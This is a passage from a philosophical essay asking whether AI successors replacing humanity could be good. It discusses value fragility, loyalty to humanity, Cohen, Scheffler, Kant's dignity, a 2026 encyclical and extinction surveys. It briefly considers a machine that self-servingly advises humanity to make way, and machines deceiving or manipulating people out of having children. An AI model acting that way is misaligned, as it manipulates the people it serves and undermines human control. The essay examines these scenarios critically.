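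The claim that value is fragile damages the appeals to evolution and descent, since neither gives a reason to expect that the machines will have every part of what is valuable. It does less harm to Shiller's argument, which assumes that designers can choose what their creations are like. But if value is fragile, that assumption leaves out nearly all the difficulty, and a design with one part missing could be worse than not replacing humans.

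One of several replies, *On the fragility of values*, distinguishes leaving a value out from adding an unwanted one. Suppose the true worth of a future can range from 0 to 1,000, and a machine maximises that worth plus a bonus for paperclips that can never exceed 1. The machine will never give up more than 1 unit of true worth, because the bonus can't make up for a larger loss. Values can therefore survive some contamination, provided that the machine has all of them to begin with and the extra goal is small.

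A machine may also produce valuable things as byproducts, the way modern industry produces carbon dioxide. Alexander notes that even a machine devoted to making paperclips would study physics. But it would study physics only as far as making paperclips required, and he is less confident that it would also produce art or music.

Yudkowsky wrote before developers trained AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing. Such systems don't get their goals at random from the range of all possible minds, and they have clearly learned a great deal about what people value. That makes his conclusion less certain than it looked in 2009. It is harder to tell whether the systems share those values or only know about them, and his argument concerns what they would do with far more power than they have had.

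In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. He points out that the theoretical arguments for this claim could easily also apply to differences between human value systems.

If every small difference in values leads to a worthless future, the argument may justify too much. Your values differ slightly from your neighbour's, and probably differ more from those of people in 2300, so you would have the same reason to deny control of the future to your neighbour and your great-grandchildren as to a machine. A Victorian who reasoned this way might have fixed Victorian opinions about women and empire for all time. Few people who quote Yudkowsky want anything like that. They can reply that humans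 are alike enough for the differences not to matter, but the evidence that humans deeply share the same wishes is weak.

Small differences in values do the most damage under "extreme optimisation", when one agent reshapes everything to suit itself. If power stays divided among many people, and perhaps machines, who leave each other room to live as they like, it is not catastrophic for some of them to have odd values. Concern about fragile value is then a reason to stop any single mind from controlling the whole future. It is still a reason not to hand everything to a machine that cares about paperclips, but a much weaker reason to dictate the values of every later mind, some of which may be wiser than ours.

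### Better by whose standards

Calling successors better requires a standard to judge them by, and philosophers disagree about where such standards come from. Some hold that things are good because we care about them, or would care about them if we were better informed. Others hold that some things are good whatever anyone thinks, much as there are infinitely many prime numbers whether or not anyone believes it.

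If value depends on our attitudes, we judge successors by our own attitudes. A world that the machines find magnificent but we would find dull is a bad one to aim for, and the machines' satisfaction counts only to the extent that we care about it. This view doesn't have to be narrow, because many of us do care whether other minds are happy. Rubin compares us to our distant ancestor, a large-eyed lemur, which could hardly have imagined a good human life. By the lemur's standards, our world may be no better than a forest. We think it is better because we judge by human standards. If the machines judge their world to be good by their own standards, that gives us no reason to want them.

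This view is awkward for Sutton. He asks us to step back from being human and take the point of view of the universe, from which the arrival of designed minds is a great event. But when Patel suggested giving AI prosocial values, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that we can all agree on, and Patel said he didn't think so. If no standard holds from every point of view, designed minds are no better than dust from the universe's point of view. Sutton's pride in the transition would then be a human attitude that other people need not share.

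If value instead doesn't depend on attitudes, more intelligent minds might see it better than we do, as opponents of slavery saw something that its defenders missed. A successor could discover that some of our favourite values are mistakes, and Yudkowsky's demand that it inherit them in detail would preserve those mistakes. But if the orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, the successor might also see what is good and not care. This view also doesn't guarantee that the truth favours succession. It may be objectively true that parents should put their own children first, or that it is wrong to end a species that wants to continue.

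People would also have trouble recognising the machines' insight. Mathematicians can check a machine's proof line by line, even if they could never have found it. If a machine argued that humanity should make way and we could follow its reasons, we could assess them as we assess Shiller's. If we could not follow them, we would have to rely on its record on moral questions where we already trust our own answers. A machine that had only learned to agree with us could do very well on those questions, and the machine advising us to make way would also be the main beneficiary of that advice.

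## Loyalty to humanity and human dignity

Some people would refuse to let machines replace us even if the machines' minds were better than ours by any standard we could respect. They might refuse out of loyalty to other human beings, or because they think a good thing that already exists deserves keeping even when something better could replace it. Others believe that human beings have a dignity that nobody may weigh against the merits of a successor.

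Someone who merely gives extra weight to human welfare must still favour the successors if their total welfare is high enough. Take again the planet where humans would have a total welfare of 700 billion and machines 9,000 billion, and assume the machines are certainly conscious. A person who counts human welfare ten times still has to favour the machines. If she counts it thirteen times, she can only just favour the humans, and if the planet could support ten times as many machines, she would need a weight of about 129. To favour the humans however many machines there are, she has to refuse to weigh the two totals against each other, and she needs a reason for refusing.

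### Williams and the benevolent visitors

Partiality means giving weight to someone or something because of one's relation to it, as parents do with their children. Bernard Williams defended partiality towards human beings in *The Human Prejudice*. He presented the argument in a Princeton lecture, which The Daily Princetonian covered in *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002).

Williams denies that anything matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. When we put human beings first, we can therefore mean that they are more important *to us*, without claiming that they are more important absolutely. Finneron-Burns borrowed this distinction from him. Williams thinks people who feel insignificant because the universe is so large are confused, since they believe we have failed a test of cosmic significance that doesn't exist.

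The usual objection is that "she's a human being" isn't a reason for treating anyone specially. Peter Singer thinks we should look at whether a creature is self-aware, rational or autonomous. Williams asks why these properties count as reasons if being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, being human counts too, because we also value human beings. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, Singer's side has returned to the cosmic point of view. And when we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking about their mental powers.

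Williams also attacks the ideal of caring about all suffering equally. Utilitarians sometimes picture an ideal observer who takes on every creature's pain and judges without bias. Williams argues that even a few seconds of this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would annihilate the planet if they could. This seems unfair to the utilitarians, because an observer who took on all the pain could also take on all the pleasure. A person can also judge that a famine abroad is as bad as one at home without being able to feel both equally, and Shiller's case for artificial replacement requires only that sort of judgment.

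In Williams's best-known case, visitors from space propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. The visitors are quite good-looking, extremely benevolent, and far more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural autonomy, or too much assertion of one's own species, makes societies unstable. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters calling on everyone to defend humanity. He argues that we would understand that call because loyalty to our species is an ethical idea we already use whenever we help someone because they are human. We have never had to spell it out, since no other species on Earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

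The visitors' rule would resemble comfortable dependence, but Williams's resisters object to being ruled by nonhumans rather than to losing self-direction. If a small council of wise human beings made every important decision instead, a defender of self-direction would complain just as much, because nearly everyone would still have no say, but a person moved only by loyalty to the species would have no complaint.

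Williams then imagines that the visitors might conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us. The collaborators have promised to judge only by principles they share with the visitors. Williams doesn't say they would have to agree, but he doesn't see how they could be sure that their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

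A collaborator can still object if the visitors plan to kill us. The principle against killing people who have done nothing to deserve it isn't peculiar to humans, and benevolent visitors could be expected to accept it. Objecting would be harder if the visitors only asked us to stop having children. Shiller proposes something close to this, and a person who wants to refuse without finding fault with the successors probably needs something like Williams's loyalty to humanity.

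### Whether loyalty to a species is like racism

People have also defended loyalty to their own race or nation, often with terrible results. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much favouring one's species resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

Williams points out that racists have seldom treated race by itself as a reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intellectual or moral weakness of the people they mistreated. "It's a human being", by contrast, works as a reason without further justification. This difference is real but not very reassuring, because some racists do appeal to loyalty to their own people alone, and their honesty about it doesn't make it acceptable.

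Williams's best reply to the charge that favoring humans is like racism depends on who can ask us to justify ourselves. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat black people is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. Williams argues that with pigs, how we should treat them is the only question there could be, since no pig can ask for a justification. But machines with experiences and projects of their own could ask for one, so his reply doesn't cover them. Williams saw the difficulty, and says that a human who thought the only question about intelligent aliens was how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

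Loyalty to humanity might justify some acts but not others. Williams compares his resisters to Basque separatists. Most of us think a Basque woman may work to keep her language alive and resist pressure to assimilate, but may not enslave her Spanish neighbours. By the same standard, human beings could decline to hand over the world to machines, but couldn't torture conscious machines or destroy them for not being human.

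Racism also wrongs people who exist, whereas a decision never to build conscious successors turns nobody away, just as a couple who decide against a third child haven't discriminated against anyone. Once the machines exist, however, they would need energy and materials, and "we were here first" would sound about as weak as it does when settlers' grandchildren say it to new immigrants. So someone who wants humans to keep the Earth without mistreating anyone has a good reason to oppose building such machines.

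Savulescu is right that nobody earns their species. But nobody earns their parents either, and few people think a daughter does wrong by visiting her own father in hospital before anyone else's. Unearned ties can justify special care, though they are much less able to justify denying others what they are owed.

### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen spent most of his career arguing for socialism, but in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) he defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. In his view, people who want to maximise value treat valuable things as containers for value. They would destroy a good painting if that were the way to get a slightly better one. Cohen thinks anyone who would do this doesn't properly value the painting, because valuing it includes wanting that painting to survive, not only wanting the world to contain as much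 beauty as possible.

Cohen separates this from personal attachment. He had used the same eraser for decades and would have hated to lose it, but he didn't expect anyone else to care. A fine painting is different, because strangers also have reason to want it kept. If humanity is like the painting, the case for preserving humanity doesn't rest on loyalty, and Williams's visitors would also have reason to preserve us.

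A conservative must want to keep something that lasts from one generation to the next, such as the species, its languages and its ways of living, since individual humans die whatever we do and nobody dies early in a peaceful replacement. Our children continue these things, and the machines of conscious replacement might not. This gives a conservative a reason that neither ancestry nor personal identity supplied for distinguishing the two cases. The same outlook can allow for transformation if it is slow enough, as when English changed almost beyond recognition after *Beowulf* without anyone deciding to replace it.

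Cohen allows that a big enough improvement can justify a loss, and he sees no reason to keep what was never valuable, such as injustice. So his conservatism would block replacing us with successors who were only a little better, but it may not block the replacement Shiller has in mind. Shiller claims that artificial lives could be *much* better than ours, and Cohen doesn't say how much better is enough.

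The bias can also apply to beings other than humans. A thoughtful Neanderthal could have wanted Neanderthals to last, with some justification, even if we are glad to exist. If conscious machines had lived on Earth for a thousand years, Cohen's argument would count against replacing them with humans or with something better than the machines.

### Later generations and present projects

Samuel Scheffler asks in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) how you would react if you knew that you would live out your normal span, but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. He also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile and humanity is slowly dying out, though nobody dies early. Scheffler conjectures that many people in these situations would lose confidence in what they do and find it hard to start a long search for a cancer treatment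 or campaign for a better constitution. He thinks even activities with no obvious connection to the future, such as enjoying art, might come to seem less worthwhile.

If he is right, the existence of strangers after our deaths matters to us more, in some ways, than our own survival. We all know we will die, and we carry on with our projects anyway.

Peaceful replacement resembles Scheffler's infertile world, except that the last people could leave some of their projects to the machines. A doctor working on Alzheimer's disease couldn't, because she would have patients for a few more decades and then none. Shiller's argument gives too little weight to people's wishes for grandchildren or a lasting city. If Scheffler is right, it also leaves out that what people do would lose purpose while they are still alive.

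Scheffler's conjecture is about psychology, and he could be wrong. Susan Wolf, who comments on his lectures in the same book, thinks people facing the end might recover from their despair and find a point in caring for one another. It is also a little puzzling that the prospect of humanity ending in a century should paralyse anybody, since hardly anyone minds that the Sun will eventually destroy the Earth. And replacement might become less harmful over time. After several generations of working alongside conscious machines, people might see them as the natural heirs of their projects, as many teachers see their pupils. So Scheffler's argument doesn't rule out replacement, but it does suggest that replacement would harm people alive today, perhaps severely.

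Nicholas Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) makes a related argument against radical enhancement, which would raise important human capacities far beyond anything now possible for us. Agar thinks some experiences and activities that are valuable for beings like us may have no value for much more powerful ones. If one of two brothers who love playing piano duets acquired a mind that worked a thousand times faster, he would wait what felt like minutes for each of his brother's notes. He would gain a great deal but lose the duets, and he might lose interest in his brother too.

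A person who is radically enhanced might not mind the change afterwards. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar warns against relying on this. He compares it to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which the duplicates that replace people are perfectly content, but their contentment gives nobody a reason to be replaced.

One reply is that children also lose interest in things they love. A boy of six might be horrified to learn that he will one day find his toy dinosaurs boring, but he would be wrong to refuse to grow up. However, his parents have made the same change, still love him, and can tell him roughly what adult life is like, while the brother with the faster mind has no one to ask what his new life will be like.

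Agar accepts moderate enhancement, but a long series of moderate steps, each leaving nearly all of a person's attachments intact, can lead to the same result as one radical step. His argument gives people alive now a reason not to want that result for themselves. It gives less reason to people halfway through the series, who will have come to value other things, and hardly any to people who don't care much about what they have now.

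### Dignity and price

Kant's account of dignity centres on the difference between forbidding a trade and setting a price for it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that whatever has a price can be replaced by something equivalent, while whatever is above all price and has no equivalent has a dignity. If human beings have dignity in this sense, it is a mistake to ask how good their successors would have to be to justify replacing them.

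Kant bases dignity on autonomy, the capacity to bind oneself by moral laws, and ascribes dignity to human nature and every other rational nature. Williams observes in a footnote that Kant nevertheless states one version of his supreme moral principle in terms of how we must treat *humanity*. Kant's interpreters commonly take "humanity" here to mean a capacity to set ends for oneself, which needn't be limited to one species. On this account, a machine that could really set its own ends and act on moral principles would have the same dignity as a person.

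A superintelligence would not have more dignity than a human, however intelligent it was, because dignity in Kant's sense doesn't come in amounts. That is enough to reject any proposal to kill people to make room for better minds, however many people or machines are involved. The same principle also protects the machines. If they had already replaced humans, it would be wrong to shut them down to bring humans back.

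Dignity gives weaker grounds for objecting to peaceful replacement, because it protects persons who exist, and people who decide not to have children violate nobody's dignity. A Kantian would examine how the change came about, and would object if machines had deceived people or manipulated them out of wanting children. If everyone had decided freely and with good information, it is hard to find anything in Kant's idea of dignity that forbids the result. If the replacements are unconscious, the Kantian also has to ask whether something that feels nothing can set ends or only behaves as if it did.

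Bostrom's *In Defence of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) distinguishes two senses of dignity. It can be a moral status that entitles its bearer to basic respect, or a quality, a kind of nobility that some people have more of than others. Bostrom argues against Kass and Fukuyama that posthumans could have dignity in both senses without taking any away from humans. He thinks a being's dignity depends on what it is and could become, but not on how it came into existence. In a later paper with Yudkowsky, he adds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of flesh and the other of silicon.

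Many people who oppose replacement could accept all of this. If humans and posthumans are equals, neither group has to disappear for the other's sake. Equal status also doesn't settle which beings people should bring into existence. Bostrom's second sense of dignity, nobility, is riskier because people who admire a nobler kind of mind may be tempted to give it a higher status. His argument works only if people keep nobility and status separate.

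### The person as image of God

The oldest ground for human dignity is religious. According to Genesis, God made human beings in his own image. The Vatican's declaration *Dignitas Infinita* (2024) concludes that everyone has dignity simply because they exist and God wills, creates and loves them. On this account, people can't lose their dignity by becoming less useful than a machine. Newborn babies and people with severe dementia also have it as fully as anybody, whereas accounts that base dignity on the ability to reason have trouble including them.

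*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) applies this tradition to artificial intelligence. Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the conditions of industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

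The third chapter is about technology and dominance. Leo describes AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and discusses responsibility, transparency and governance. He then turns to "what must not be lost", where he addresses transhumanism and posthumanism, the idea that human beings as we know them should be superseded or lose their central place, and treats both as narratives that underlie the promises of AI. Next he discusses "the limit, the heart, the grandeur of the human person", and then presents an authentic "more than human", which he finds in grace and Christian humanism. Another heading, "Two cities and two loves", recalls Augustine's contrast between a community built on love of self and one built on love of God.

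Leo agrees with the transhumanists that people can become more than they are, but he disagrees about how. In Christian teaching, this happens through grace, God's free gift of help and of a share in his own life. Nobody can manufacture grace, and a person who receives it is still a limited creature who will grow old and die. A Christian can therefore put limits and grandeur side by side, as Leo's heading does, while a transhumanist sees the limits mainly as faults to repair.

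National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, a commentary on the encyclical, notes that the subject of Leo's first sentence is humanity rather than Christ. He describes humanity's task of shaping its own era in terms of dignity, justice and fraternity, none of which is specifically Christian. John Paul II had begun with the Incarnation, the belief that God became a human being. The commentary's explanation is that people who have lost their sense of humanity's grandeur couldn't make sense of God wanting to become human, so the case for Christian humanism now has to start from a natural humanism.

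A reader who doesn't believe in God can therefore accept part of Leo's argument. She can agree that people's worth doesn't depend on how well they perform, and that love and courage owe a lot to our vulnerability, as Nussbaum argued without theology. She can also accept subsidiarity, one of the social principles Leo sets out, which in Catholic teaching means that a higher authority shouldn't take over what individuals and smaller communities can do for themselves. This is an objection to comfortable dependence even on machines that would decide better, because people only have to be capable of doing something themselves for the principle to apply.

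She can't accept that grace is what people are really looking for when they want to be more than human. She also lacks Leo's reason for thinking that people have equal worth whatever their abilities. She may believe this just as firmly, but she will have to treat it as a basic commitment or look for another reason for it, perhaps in Williams's loyalty to humanity.

The biggest difference is in how a believer can respond to a successor. She can say that its better capacities are irrelevant, because human dignity never depended on capacities. Christians also have a reason to think that God is concerned with humans in particular. Williams mentions the old argument that God showed human superiority by choosing a human being for the Incarnation. A Catholic would presumably say that humanity is a gift people have no right to discard in favour of an improvement, which comes closer to a real prohibition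 than anything in Cohen or Kant. Without the theology, it is much harder to show that no successor could be good enough to replace humans.

Even a theological basis for human dignity doesn't prove that machines must lack what humans have. In 1950, Alan Turing considered the objection that God gives souls to humans but not to machines. He replied that an omnipotent God could give a machine a soul, and that engineers who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do by having children. A believer can accept this and still answer that God's ability to give machines souls is no evidence that he has done so.

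### What people say about human extinction

Philosophers on both sides make claims about what people care about, and psychologists have partly tested those claims. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's by asking participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who picks the latter thinks extinction is uniquely bad, since they judge the last 20 per cent of deaths to matter more than the first 80 per cent.

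Different groups read different versions. One was about zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third added a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future, while extinction would rule that out. The last version described that future as a utopia without war, crime or depression. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

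| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 |

In a separate sample of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95 per cent in the utopian one.

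Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and so don't think much about the long term. Participants were readier to see the end of a species as special when the victims were zebras, which supports this conclusion. The finding doesn't count against Williams, whose example was people in a burning building. Someone can be loyal to human beings by caring about each of them without caring especially about the species.

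The sterility version comes closest to the peaceful futures discussed here. It roughly doubled the figure among British participants, but the increase among Americans was smaller and not statistically significant. The utopian version had the largest effect, but the reason is unclear. Unlike the other versions, it told participants that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. Some may have been reacting to that loss rather than to the happiness of future people, and machines could preserve the knowledge and much of the culture.

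In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. In three samples of 143 to 251 people, 66 to 70 per cent said it would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Conscious machines could continue that progress, and a peaceful replacement needn't cause that pain. Most participants had pictured a catastrophe with great suffering, so we can't infer from their answers how they would judge a peaceful replacement.

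Polls on AI mostly measure what people fear and expect. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69 per cent of 1,509 US adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans in the summer of 2025. Neither result shows whether people would mind being succeeded by machines with good lives. A better test would add a fourth outcome to the experiment by Schubert and colleagues, in which humans die out peacefully and conscious machines inherit their culture. If participants found this nearly as bad as plain extinction, they would value humanity itself and not just what it has produced.

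Even a clear poll result wouldn't show that loyalty to humanity is justified. A poll of white Americans in 1900 would have found wide support for loyalty to their race. The answers also don't look like settled convictions, since the share giving them goes from 23 to 77 per cent when a few sentences are added.

Surveys are better evidence about consent. If two thirds of people think human extinction would be bad, a company that set out to replace humanity couldn't claim to be doing what people want and would have to explain what gave it the right to decide for them. Someone who thinks Williams was defending a prejudice can also object on these grounds.
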